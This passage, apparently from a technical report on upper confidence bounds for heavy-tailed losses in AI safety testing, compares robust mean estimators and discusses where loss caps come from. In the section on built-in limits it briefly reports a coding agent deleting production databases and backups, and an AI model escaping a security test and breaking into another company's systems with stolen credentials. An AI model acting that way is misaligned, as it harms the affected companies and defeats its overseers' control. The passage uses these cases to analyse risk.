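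The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of the smallest and largest observations and averages the rest, has the same fault. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) proved in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that it too has a sub-Gaussian margin for every distribution with a finite variance. For δ = 0.05, their theorem requires discarding five observations at each end. In the running example, this removes five zeros and, if the test contains five or fewer losses of 1,000, all of those losses, which leaves a trimmed mean of about 0.0095. The guarantee that needs only a finite variance has a margin of about 4.1, although much smaller constants are possible under stronger assumptions.

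These results are consistent with the guarantees, since an error of 0.1 is well inside a margin of 0.98 or 4.1. But reporting the estimate alone would be misleading, because a system that never caused a loss of 1,000 would also get an estimate of about 0.01, and readers could not tell the two apart. Calling the estimate "robust" would mislead them further, because the method is robust to the observations that account for 91 percent of the mean loss.

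### Shortcuts that avoid assuming σ

Using the sample standard deviation s instead of an assumed value for σ fails for the same reason as the normal bound. In a test without an extreme loss, the margin falls from 0.98 to 0.0097, and the upper bound is 0.019, less than a fifth of the true mean. Coverage is 63 percent, the same as for the normal bound, although the margin is about six times as large.

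No other formula can fully fix this. Suppose evaluators could always compute valid intervals from the data alone, with lengths proportional to the true σ√((1 + ln(1/δ))/n). Devroye and colleagues showed that evaluators could then combine the intervals for different δ into a single estimate with a sub-Gaussian margin at all of those confidence levels. They also proved that no such estimate exists when σ could lie anywhere in a wide enough range, so evaluators cannot always compute such intervals.

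A second shortcut uses the spread of the block averages. With 24 blocks, the 17th smallest average is a valid 95 percent upper bound on the *median* of the distribution of block averages. In the running example, this bound is about 0.012. It reaches the true mean only if at least eight blocks contain an extreme loss, so its coverage of the mean is about three in a million. Adding a normal margin based on the standard deviation of the block averages works somewhat better, because one extreme loss makes that standard deviation large. This method still fails in every test without an extreme loss, so its coverage is again about 63 percent.

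The spread of the block averages would be informative if the loss were not too skewed. Devroye and colleagues define a class of distributions in which the average of a large enough block has at least a one-in-three chance of being at or above μ and at least a one-in-three chance of being at or below it. The highest of eight independent block averages would then fall below μ with probability at most (2/3)⁸, or about 4 percent, and could serve as an upper bound. If the running example is split into eight blocks, each average has only a 12 percent chance of exceeding μ, well short of one in three. Using this bound therefore requires another assumption about the tail, that the loss belongs to this class.

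*Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) needs no assumed σ, but it requires the distribution to be symmetric. For each candidate mean, the method randomly flips the signs of the observations' differences from that mean and recomputes median-of-means. It rejects the candidate if the original result is unusually low among the recomputed ones. Coverage is exact at every sample size for symmetric distributions, even those with infinite variance. But a loss that is zero in 99 percent of episodes and otherwise positive is far from symmetric. With 24 blocks in the running example, the method would reject the true mean as too high in almost every test.

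The spread of a trimmed sample has similar limits. Oliveira and colleagues proved that this spread can give accurate intervals of nearly the normal length, but only if a moment of order above 2 is small enough relative to the sample size. The running example is far from meeting that condition. With five observations trimmed at each end, the upper bound would be about 0.011.

### Where the method is useful

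Median-of-means suits losses with moderate tails, such as the running costs of agents on routine tasks, if every block contains many of the episodes that make up most of the mean. The block averages are then nearly symmetric, so the bias is small. Lugosi and Mendelson give a theorem by Minsker and Strawn that makes this precise. When the third moment is small enough relative to the block size, evaluators can use far more blocks, and the same number of blocks works for many confidence levels. With the running example's skewness, however, this condition requires about 19 million episodes at δ = 0.05.

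The median-of-means margin grows slowly with 1/δ, which is most valuable when evaluators need many bounds to hold at once. Suppose they estimate 1,000 mean losses, for different systems or kinds of harm, and want a 95 percent chance that every bound is correct. The simplest approach gives each bound an error probability of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Chebyshev's inequality then gives the sample mean a margin of 141σ/√n, compared with 17.8σ/√n for median-of-means, so evaluators using the sample mean would need 63 times as many episodes to get the same margin.

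Sometimes the number of means is infinite. Evaluators might compare every possible threshold for a safety filter on the same episodes and choose the best one afterwards, so the error guarantee has to cover all thresholds simultaneously. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, proved that median-of-means can provide this. They require a common limit on a moment of order between 1 and 2, and a finite set of N functions that approximates the whole collection closely on most blocks. With a finite variance, the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε is of order

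$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second one. If some function had bad averages in half of the real blocks, it would very probably have few bad averages in the second sample. But the two samples have the same distribution, so randomly swapping matching blocks between them would rarely produce such an imbalance. The probability of such an imbalance falls exponentially with the number of blocks, so it can remain small even when summed over all N functions.

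Høgsgaard and Paudice apply the theorem to regression and to k-means clustering, which groups data around k centers. An earlier clustering guarantee for the sample mean required a finite fourth moment and a number of observations proportional to 1/δ, but theirs requires neither. They did not try to optimize the theorem's constants, which are too large to use in setting the size of a real test. The theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks, and with σ = 10 and ε = 1 each block needs about 10 million episodes, for a total of about 72 billion.

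Robust estimates also help when some scores are wrong, for example because an automated grader misreads an episode. One absurdly high score can move the sample mean by any amount, but it spoils only one block. With 24 blocks, even 11 wrong scores cannot push the median outside the range of the unspoiled averages. Oliveira and colleagues proved a stronger result for the trimmed mean. If up to a share η of the scores is wrong in any way at all, and evaluators trim slightly more than that share from each end, the error stays within a constant multiple of

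$$\sigma\sqrt{\eta}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The first term does not shrink as the test grows, since more episodes bring more wrong scores, but no estimator can improve on its order. Trimming removes a score of 1,000 whether it is a grading error or a real disaster, so evaluators need to read the highest-scoring episodes before discarding any.

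## Catoni's estimator and other bounds that assume a limited variance

In the running example, median-of-means has a margin of 0.98 when evaluators correctly assume that the standard deviation σ is at most 10. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, introduced an estimator that needs the same assumption and has a margin of 0.245. It uses all the losses together instead of splitting the sample into blocks, and it reduces the influence of the extreme ones.

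### How the estimator works

The sample mean is the number θ at which the deviations X − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimator first passes each deviation through a function ψ that is almost a straight line near zero but grows only logarithmically for large deviations. One such function is

$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{x}{\lambda}+\dfrac{x^2}{2\lambda^2}\right), & x\ge 0,\\[2ex] -\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{x}{\lambda}+\dfrac{x^2}{2\lambda^2}\right), & x<0.\end{cases}$$

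The scale λ sets the point at which the damping begins. Deviations much smaller than λ count almost in full, and deviations much larger than λ count for far less than their size. The procedure is:

1. Choose δ and the assumed σ, and compute the margin Δ and the scale λ from the formulas below.
2. Pick a trial value θ, apply ψ to every deviation X − θ, and add up the results.
3. If the sum is positive, θ is too low. If the sum is negative, θ is too high.
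4. Start with the interval from the smallest loss to the largest, try its midpoint, keep the half that contains the zero, and repeat until the interval is short enough. The result is the estimate $\hat\mu$.
5. Report $\hat\mu+\Delta$ as the upper bound.

The search in step 4, called bisection, always works because the sum never rises as θ rises. If the largest loss is 1,000, the search finds the estimate to within 0.0001 after 24 halvings.

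Other functions have the same guarantee. Catoni's proof needs only a nondecreasing ψ that stays between two envelopes:

$$-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{x}{\lambda}+\frac{x^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)\;\le\;\psi(x)\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{x}{\lambda}+\frac{x^2}{2\lambda^2}\right).$$

The function above is the widest choice and keeps the estimate closest to the sample mean. The narrowest choice stops growing once a deviation exceeds λ.

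### Why the margin holds

The upper bound is too low only if the estimate lies more than Δ below μ. In that case, the sum S at θ = μ − Δ is zero or negative, because the sum falls as θ rises. The proof limits the probability that S ≤ 0, or equivalently that $e^{-S}\ge 1$.

The lower envelope gives $e^{-\psi(x)}\le 1-x/\lambda+x^2/(2\lambda^2)$. In the sum S, each x is X − μ + Δ, which has mean Δ and a mean square of at most σ² + Δ². For a single episode, therefore,

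$$E\!\left[e^{-\psi(X-\mu+\Delta)}\right]\le 1-\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta^2}{2\lambda^2}\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2+\Delta^2}{2\lambda^2}\right).$$

The episodes are independent, so the expected value of $e^{-S}$ is at most the right-hand side raised to the power n. The choice λ = (σ² + Δ²)/Δ makes this as small as possible, and Markov's inequality then gives

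$$P(\hat\mu<\mu-\Delta)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2(\sigma^2+\Delta^2)}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for Δ gives the one-sided margin

$$\Delta=\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-2\ln(1/\delta)}} .$$

It exists whenever n is greater than 2 ln(1/δ), which means at least six episodes for δ = 0.05. The same argument with the upper envelope limits overestimates, so a two-sided interval has an error probability of at most 2δ.

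The logarithm in ψ cancels the exponential in the proof and leaves a quadratic, whose expected value depends only on the mean and the variance. If ψ did not damp the deviations, the half of the proof that bounds overestimates would require the expected value of $e^{X/\lambda}$, which is infinite for any loss that is heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

The scale λ depends on δ, so evaluators have to choose δ before they compute the estimate. Catoni also gives a version with λ = σ√(n/2), which produces a single estimate that works for every confidence level. Its margin grows with ln(1/δ) instead of √ln(1/δ). In the running example, that raises the margin from 0.245 to 0.283 at δ = 0.05, and from 0.43 to 0.72 at δ = 0.0001.

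With 100 observations and a two-sided confidence level of 98 percent, the guaranteed error of Catoni's estimator is less than half the worst-case error of the sample mean. Catoni also found gains on less contrived distributions. In experiments with mixtures of two or three normal distributions, the estimator's intervals could be more than 25 percent narrower than the sample mean's at sample sizes from 100 to 2,000.

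### With the right σ and the wrong one

With σ = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the margin is 0.245 and λ is about 409. If the test contains 99 losses of 1 and no loss of 1,000, the damping has almost no effect. The estimate is 0.0099 and the upper bound is about 0.255, a little over twice the true mean of 0.1099.

If one loss of 1,000 occurs, the widest ψ counts it as about 761. The estimate is then 0.086, while the sample mean is 0.110, and the upper bound is 0.331. The same ψ would count a loss of 1,000,000 as only about 6,100. With the narrowest ψ, any loss far above 409 counts as 283, so one loss of 1,000 raises the bound only to 0.283.

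The estimate can't be negative, so the bound is at least 0.245 in every test and its coverage is 100 percent. As with median-of-means, most of the bound comes from the assumed σ rather than the data.

If evaluators wrongly assume σ = 1, the margin shrinks to 0.024 and λ to 41. If the test contains no loss of 1,000, the upper bound is about 0.034, less than a third of the true mean. One such loss raises the bound only to 0.058, because with the smaller λ, ψ reduces the loss to 236. The bound reaches the true mean only if the test contains at least four losses of 1,000, so its coverage is about 2 percent, compared with 63 percent for the normal bound.

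An attentive evaluator would catch many of these failures. If σ were 1, a loss of 1,000 would occur in at most about one in a million episodes, and at most about 1 percent of 10,000-episode tests would contain one. Seeing one is therefore good evidence that the cap is wrong. But 37 percent of tests contain no such loss, and in those the evaluator gets no warning.

### How close the margin is to the best possible

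Catoni chose the envelopes because they made the proof work. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, instead searched for the best function. They fixed a margin Δ and minimized the worst-case probability that an estimate misses the mean by more than Δ, over all distributions with standard deviation at most σ. Finding the best nondecreasing ψ is a convex optimization problem that reduces to choosing two numbers. The solution again lies between two logarithmic envelopes, with two parameters instead of Catoni's single λ.

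For this optimal function, the probability of an error above Δ in a given direction is at most $e^{-nr}$, where

$$r=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Van Parys and Zwart also proved that no estimator of any kind has a faster exponential rate. Solving $e^{-nr}=\delta$ gives a margin of

$$\Delta=\sigma\sqrt{e^{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}-1}.$$

In the running example, this differs from Catoni's margin only in the fifth decimal place. The improvement matters in very small tests. With 10 episodes and δ = 0.05, the optimal margin is 0.91σ and Catoni's is 1.22σ.

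In the limit of high confidence, the constant √2 can't be lowered either. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies the variance cap, so no estimator can have a margin below the normal one. As δ falls toward zero, the normal margin approaches σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is Catoni's margin for large n. In the running example, the normal margin is 0.164 and Catoni's is 0.245 at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.0001, they are 0.372 and 0.430.

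The hardest distributions for an estimator here have two possible values, roughly σ below zero and σ above it, with nearly equal probabilities. They look nothing like a rare disaster, and they never occur in a safety test because a loss can't be negative. A better bound than Catoni's is therefore possible, and the Pinelis-Utev inequality provides one.

### When σ is unknown

Catoni's estimator needs a value for σ to set λ, even if the analyst doesn't report a margin. Catoni removes this requirement with Lepski's method. The analyst lists many possible caps on the variance, computes an estimate and an interval for each, and divides the permitted error probability among them. The final estimate is the midpoint of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. The error of this estimate is small relative to the true σ, whatever its value.

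Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, achieved the best constant without knowledge of σ. For any distribution with a finite variance, their estimate is within

$$\sigma\,(1+o(1))\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the mean with probability at least 1 − δ. The term o(1) is an extra factor that vanishes in the limit. Van Parys and Zwart point out that it is certain to vanish only when ln(1/δ) grows but remains much smaller than n, whereas Catoni's formula is explicit at every sample size above the minimum.

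As with median-of-means, the error guarantee still contains the unknown σ, so neither method gives evaluators an upper confidence bound. In the running example, if a test has no loss of 1,000, the estimates for caps of σ = 0.1, 1 and 10 are all close to 0.01. Their intervals therefore overlap, and Lepski's method selects a cap far below the true one. Reporting the interval for that cap would give an upper bound close to 0.01.

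Estimating the variance robustly has the same limitation. *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025) estimates the mean and variance together, and compares this joint estimator with the sample mean and with Catoni's estimator using either the true or the sample variance. On three heavy-tailed distributions, with tails like those of Student's t with 2.1 degrees of freedom, all three robust estimators were more accurate than the sample mean, and the joint one was the best overall. But these results are about how accurate an estimate is. If evaluators also use the sample standard deviation to set the margin, a test without an extreme loss gives an upper bound of 0.012.

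Error bars based on a normal approximation don't solve this either. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) studies how well a normal curve approximates the distribution of Catoni's estimator, including a version that can be used without knowing the variance. In the running example, the estimate depends mainly on whether the test contains zero, one or two losses of 1,000, so its distribution is far from normal.

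A computable interval requires further assumptions. In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) introduce a parameter that separates easy distributions, which allow intervals of sub-Gaussian length with σ unknown, from hard ones, which don't. They construct intervals of the best possible length, which in their experiments kept the intended coverage on asymmetric and heavy-tailed data where other methods failed. The 1956 theorem rules out an interval that is valid for every distribution, so evaluators still need some reason to believe that their system isn't one of the hard cases. Catoni's alternative is to assume a cap on the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight based on the fourth moment.

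### Losses with infinite variance

If the variance may be infinite, evaluators can instead assume a limit on $M_r=E|X-\mu|^r$ for some r between 1 and 2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Catoni's M-estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*, replaced the squared term in the envelopes with a term of order r:

$$-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{x}{\lambda}+\frac{1}{r}\left|\frac{x}{\lambda}\right|^r\right)\le\psi(x)\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{x}{\lambda}+\frac{1}{r}\left|\frac{x}{\lambda}\right|^r\right).$$

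The proof follows the same steps as before, except that the equation for the margin no longer has an explicit solution, so Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the solution. The resulting margin has the same order as the median-of-means margin under the same assumption.

For a Pareto distribution with both positive and negative values, they compared their guaranteed error with upper and lower limits on the worst-case error of the sample mean. The new estimator had an advantage only when δ was small enough, and the advantage was larger when r was close to 1.

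The factor 1/r in the envelopes isn't the best choice. Bhatt, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance*, use

$$C_r=\left(\frac{r-1}{r}\right)^{r/2}\left(\frac{2-r}{r-1}\right)^{(2-r)/2},$$

which is about 0.44 instead of 0.67 when r = 1.5. In large samples, this and a tighter analysis reduce the constant in front of the margin from about 1.92 to 1.09. Van Parys and Zwart proved that in the limit of high confidence no estimator can have a smaller constant. The hardest distributions in their proof have three possible values, and most of the probability is at zero.

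In the running example, $M_{1.5}$ is about 3.2. Evaluators who knew this would get a margin of about 0.3 from the formula of Chen and colleagues and about 0.17 with the improved constant. The second margin is smaller than Catoni's 0.245, even though a cap on $M_{1.5}$ permits an infinite variance. This is possible because the cap on $M_{1.5}$ is stricter than the cap on the variance for losses the test is likely to detect, and looser only for much rarer ones. A loss that occurs in three episodes out of 10,000, about the rarest that a test of this size can be expected to detect, can be at most about 485 under the cap on $M_{1.5}$ and about 578 under σ = 10. For a loss that occurs once in a million episodes, the limits are about 21,700 and 10,000.

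The advantage disappears in larger tests, because the margin for r = 1.5 shrinks only in inverse proportion to the cube root of n. With a million episodes, that margin is about 0.034, compared with 0.024 for Catoni's bound.

### Catoni-style confidence sequences

Catoni's guarantee applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, extended it to a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the mean. Like the betting bound, the sequence stays valid however often evaluators check it.

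The construction is also similar, but with a variance cap in place of a range cap. For each episode i, choose a scale $\lambda_i$ using only earlier losses, and let $\psi_i$ be Catoni's function with that scale. The factor

$$\exp\!\left(-\psi_i(X_i-\mu)-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda_i^2}\right)$$

has an expected value of at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the running product ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Evaluators can therefore reject any candidate mean m for which

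$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i(X_i-m)\;\le\;-\ln\frac1\delta-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda_i^2}.$$

The smallest rejected m is the upper bound. The episodes don't have to be independent, but each loss must have mean μ and variance at most σ², given everything before it.

Wang and Ramdas tested the confidence sequence on data from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 25. They checked 95 percent intervals after every observation, up to 800, and recorded how often at least one interval so far had missed the mean. Catoni's ordinary interval exceeded the 5 percent error limit early on, and in theory it is certain to miss the mean eventually if monitoring never stops. The confidence sequence stayed within the limit. A cruder way to get the same protection is to give each of Catoni's intervals a small share of the error probability. In one comparison, this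 took 880 observations to show that a mean was above zero, while the confidence sequence took 246.

These data are symmetric, so the simulations don't test the skewness that makes losses hard to bound. The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on symmetry, though, and the extra width matters more for a safety test. Wang and Ramdas consider it quite small. With a one-sided version of their recommended scales, the margin in the running example is about 0.48 after 10,000 episodes, twice that of the fixed-sample bound.

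Evaluators who have a target sample size can avoid most of the extra margin from early checks by keeping the scale constant at about 409. If no extreme loss occurs, the margin is about 0.37 after 5,000 episodes and 0.245 after 10,000, the same as without early checks. But with a constant scale the margin can't fall below 0.12, however long the test continues. Scales that grow during the test allow it to shrink toward zero.

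Wang and Ramdas also give a version for infinite variance, which Bhatt and colleagues tightened with their constant $C_r$. For finite variance, Bhatt and colleagues proved a lower limit on the width of confidence sequences and found that Wang and Ramdas's first result came close to this limit but didn't reach it. A refined version by Wang and Ramdas shrinks at the fastest possible rate, but its constants are so large that it had no benefit in their experiments of up to 10,000 observations.

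### The Pinelis-Utev bound

Damping large losses protects Catoni's estimate from being too high. An upper confidence bound fails only when the estimate is too low, and here a nonnegative loss needs no damping, since no single episode can pull the average far down. An inequality by Pinelis and Utev uses this fact. For nonnegative losses with c = σ/μ, and any t between 0 and μ,

$$P(\bar X\le t)\;\le\;\exp\!\left\{-\frac{n}{c^2+1}\left[1+\frac{t}{\mu}\ln\frac{t}{e\mu}\right]\right\}.$$

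Bates and colleagues turn this into an upper bound by assuming a cap on c. They replace t with the observed sample mean and take the largest μ for which the right-hand side is at least δ.

As the candidate μ increases, the expression in square brackets approaches 1, so the right-hand side never falls below $e^{-n/(c^2+1)}$. If that floor is above δ, no candidate can be rejected and the bound is infinite. In the running example, c² + 1 is about 8,280, so the floor is 0.30 for 10,000 episodes and doesn't fall to 0.05 until about 24,800 episodes.

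A sharper inequality couldn't remove this obstacle. If a system causes a loss of b with probability one in 8,280 and no harm otherwise, its c is the same for every b. A test of 10,000 episodes misses the loss 30 percent of the time. The cap on c limits how rare the loss can be, but b could still be any amount. The bound is also loose just above 24,800 episodes. If the sample mean equals the true mean, the upper bound is about 2.7 with 30,000 episodes and 0.29 with 100,000.

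In their simulations with unbounded losses, Bates and colleagues estimated c from each sample. The resulting bound had valid coverage. It was much wider than the normal bound, but the difference shrank as the samples grew. From these simulations, they judged that about 1,000 observations are enough to bring an upper bound within 10 percent of the mean for squared-t and log-normal losses, and about 10,000 for gamma losses.

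That is optimistic for the heavier tails. Their heavy-tailed log-normal has a true c of about 7.3. With that c and their δ of 0.1, a sample mean equal to the true mean gives a bound 84 percent above it at 1,000 observations and 18 percent above it at 10,000. For the heavy-tailed squared t, the true c is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the good coverage depended on the inequality being loose.

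The same inequality is far more useful with a cap on σ itself. For each candidate μ, evaluators can replace c with σ/μ, which makes c² + 1 equal to (σ² + μ²)/μ². Large candidates then have a small c and are easy to reject, so the bound is finite whenever n is greater than ln(1/δ). After a harmless test it is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n-\ln(1/\delta)}},$$

or 0.173 in the running example. This is almost exactly the smallest value any valid bound can have under the same variance cap. The table compares this version with Catoni's bound, using the widest ψ, for tests with 99 ordinary losses.

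| Losses of 1,000 in the test | Catoni, σ = 10 | Pinelis-Utev, σ = 10 | Catoni, σ = 1 | Pinelis-Utev, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.255 | 0.194 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.321 | 0.058 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.430 | 0.082 | 0.235 |

With the correct cap, the Pinelis-Utev bound is lower than Catoni's in the 74 percent of tests that contain at most one extreme loss. With the wrong cap of σ = 1, both bounds fail when no extreme loss occurs. But the Pinelis-Utev bound is never below the sample mean, so a single loss of 1,000 lifts it above the true mean of 0.1099. Its coverage with this cap is 63 percent, compared with 2 percent for Catoni's bound.

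## Where the assumed limits come from, and what each rules out

Each upper bound in the last three sections depends on a number that evaluators assume before the test, such as a range cap B or a variance cap σ². Evaluators can judge more easily whether a cap such as σ = 10 is reasonable if they translate it into a claim about how often a loss of a given size can occur.

### Caps as claims about an unseen event

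A severe event that has probability p in each episode and causes a loss of b adds pb to the mean loss. If the event doesn't occur in n episodes, the rule of three limits p to about 3/n, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 episodes. The test sets no limit on b, so that limit has to come from the cap.

If losses are capped at B, the unseen event adds at most 3B/n to the mean loss, which is 0.30 in the running example with B = 1,000. If the variance is capped at σ² instead, an event with probability p and loss b adds about pb² to the variance, so b can't exceed about σ/√p. The event then adds at most about σ√p to the mean loss, or σ√(3/n) when p is as high as the test allows. With σ = 10, that is 0.17. Both figures match the lowest upper bound that a valid method can give after a test that shows no harm.

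The table shows how much an unseen event could add to the mean loss, for three probabilities of that event. The last row uses the cap of 3.2 on $M_{1.5}=E|X-\mu|^{1.5}$, which allows an infinite variance.

| Cap | p = 3 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| σ = 10 | 0.17 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| $M_{1.5}$ = 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

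In every row, rarer events contribute less, so the worst case is the most frequent event the test could plausibly have missed. Without a cap, even much rarer events could contribute any amount.

In the running example, one unit is $100. Assuming σ = 10 then means that a loss of $100,000 occurs at most about once in 10,000 episodes, a loss of $1 million at most once in a million, and a loss of $10 million at most once in 100 million. People who know the system can argue about these claims. The example's loss of 1,000 units ($100,000) occurs exactly as often as the cap allows, since 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100.

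### Estimating σ with a cap on the kurtosis

Evaluators who can't name a value for σ may try to estimate it. Catoni shows how to do this with a cap on the kurtosis,

$$\kappa=\frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

The method splits the losses into small blocks and computes the variance within each block. It damps large block variances the way Catoni's mean estimator damps large losses, which gives an estimate of σ². It then uses that estimate to estimate the mean. In large samples, the margin approaches the one for a known variance.

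For a loss that is either 0 or b, the kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, or roughly 1/p, regardless of b. A cap of κ on the kurtosis therefore rules out any event that is rarer than about one in κ and accounts for most of the variance. A rarer event is still possible if it contributes little. If its share of the variance is s, the kurtosis is at least about s²/p, so s can be at most about √(κp). With κ = 60, an event that occurs once in 10,000 episodes can make up at most 8 percent of the variance. In the running example, such an event makes up almost all of the variance, and the kurtosis is about 10,000.

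Catoni's simplest guarantee for the variance estimate requires

$$\ln\frac1\epsilon\;\le\;\frac{n}{36(\kappa-1)}-\frac18,$$

where 2ε is the permitted probability of error. At 95 percent confidence, a test of 10,000 episodes allows a kurtosis of at most about 74. The running example would need about 1.4 million episodes.

When the kurtosis is unknown, Catoni suggests setting the cap to 6n/1000 for samples of at least 1,000. For 10,000 episodes, that is 60. An event that occurs once in 60 episodes would appear about 167 times in that many, so using the rule amounts to assuming that the events that drive the variance have already occurred many times. This may be reasonable for the running costs of an agent on routine tasks, but it is wrong for rare disasters. In the running example, even the ordinary losses of 1, which occur about once in 100 episodes, have a kurtosis of 99 on their own, which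 is above the cap.

Evaluators who also estimate the kurtosis from test data still need a cap on a higher moment, and however many moments they estimate, the last cap has to come from outside the data. The accuracy of a sample average of X² depends on the fourth moment, and the accuracy for X⁴ depends on the eighth. Catoni notes that estimating the variance at any predictable rate requires further information, for instance about higher moments. Each step makes the problem harder, because higher moments depend even more on events that the test misses. A loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million adds 0.001 to the mean, 1 to the variance, a million to the fourth moment and 10¹⁸ to the eighth, and a test of 10,000 episodes misses it 99 percent of the time.

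### Limits from a scoring scale

The easiest way to get a range cap is to score harm on a scale with a top grade. This guarantees a cap on the score but doesn't limit the harm itself, because the top grade covers every harm at or above a given severity.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight language models, using a scale with eight levels above zero, and compared how well several families of distributions fitted the results. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, an ordinary exponential for four, and a plain power law for none. The researchers call 17 of the models heavy tailed, but only in the sense that errors became rarer with severity more slowly than an exponential predicts over the eight levels. They point out that a bounded scale can't support claims about the tail beyond it.

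Suppose evaluators in the running example score losses on a scale from 0 to 100, so a loss of 1,000 gets a score of 100. The mean score is 0.0199, while the mean loss is 0.1099. In a test with no extreme loss, Gaffke's bound for a cap of 100 is 0.040, which is valid for the mean score but far below the mean loss. Readers who take the score as a measure of damage would be misled even though the calculation is correct.

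### Limits built into the system

Developers can also make a cap true by building it into the system. If an agent can use at most two million tokens per task, at $10 per million, its tokens can't cost more than $20 per task. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance models to software subscriptions, explains that usage caps can control the cost of a request because that cost is a sum of parts the provider can observe, such as input tokens. Health insurers have no comparable way to break down a medical claim in advance.

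A limit of this kind bounds only the losses it controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. A cap on tokens or spending would hardly have helped, since deleting a database takes few tokens. A tighter permission limit could have prevented the loss, because the agent had used an access token with too many permissions.

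Permission limits in turn depend on the security of the system that enforces them. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), from the cyber insurer Resilience, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed. One of OpenAI's models escaped a security test, gained internet access, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A value of B based on the assumption that the model would stay inside the test environment would have been too low.

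A limit may fail so rarely that testing misses it. If a spending limit fails once in a million episodes and each failure causes a loss of 1,000,000 units, failures add 1 to the mean loss, about nine times the mean in the running example. A test of 10,000 ordinary episodes would probably contain no failure. But engineers can examine the limit separately by reviewing its code and paying people to attack it, which is an advantage over a cap that rests only on a belief about the tail.

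### Expert judgment and insurance data

Where no built-in limit applies, someone has to judge how bad the losses can get. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes one way. The analyst starts with a distribution for a similar process without AI, such as delays in mechanical warehouse picking. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ, which controls how heavy the tail is, and revise both as incidents accumulate.

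The mean extreme loss is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. For a generalized Pareto distribution that starts at zero, the mean is the scale divided by 1 − ξ. With the scale fixed, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the mean by five, and at ξ = 1 the mean becomes infinite. Experts who agree that severe failures are rare could easily disagree by that much about ξ, and a test without any severe failures can't resolve the disagreement.

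Insurers would normally use past claims, but few claims exist for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies missing data on the frequency and severity of losses as an obstacle to pricing, and proposes a federal incident database at NIST, modeled on the reporting system for aviation safety. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that even good actuarial tables would quickly go out of date because the technology changes so fast, and describes tables that insurers would generate from simulated deployments instead. Simulations can supply frequencies only for the kinds of failure that their designers think to include.

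Analysts therefore borrow evidence about severity from neighboring fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checked its severity scale for AI agents against documented losses that ranged from small customer-service disputes to software outages costing hundreds of millions of dollars and a payment disruption costing billions. It also matched nearly all of 10,037 public cyber incidents to the kinds of loss in its model. It did not use these records to estimate how often agents will cause such losses.

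The comparison suggests how high a credible range cap might have to be for an agent with access to important infrastructure. If the cap B is $1 billion, a mean loss of $300,000 per episode could go undetected even after 10,000 harmless episodes. Reducing that figure to $1 would take three billion harmless episodes.

In cyber insurance, too, a small share of claims can account for most of the losses. According to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026), extortion made up 5.8 percent of claims in the first half of 2026 but 73 percent of incurred losses. The average extortion claim therefore cost about 44 times as much as the average non-extortion claim. Resilience reported no AI-specific losses in its portfolio for the same period. Their absence is some evidence about how often insured companies suffered such losses, but it gives no evidence about how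 large the first one will be.

### Extending the observed tail

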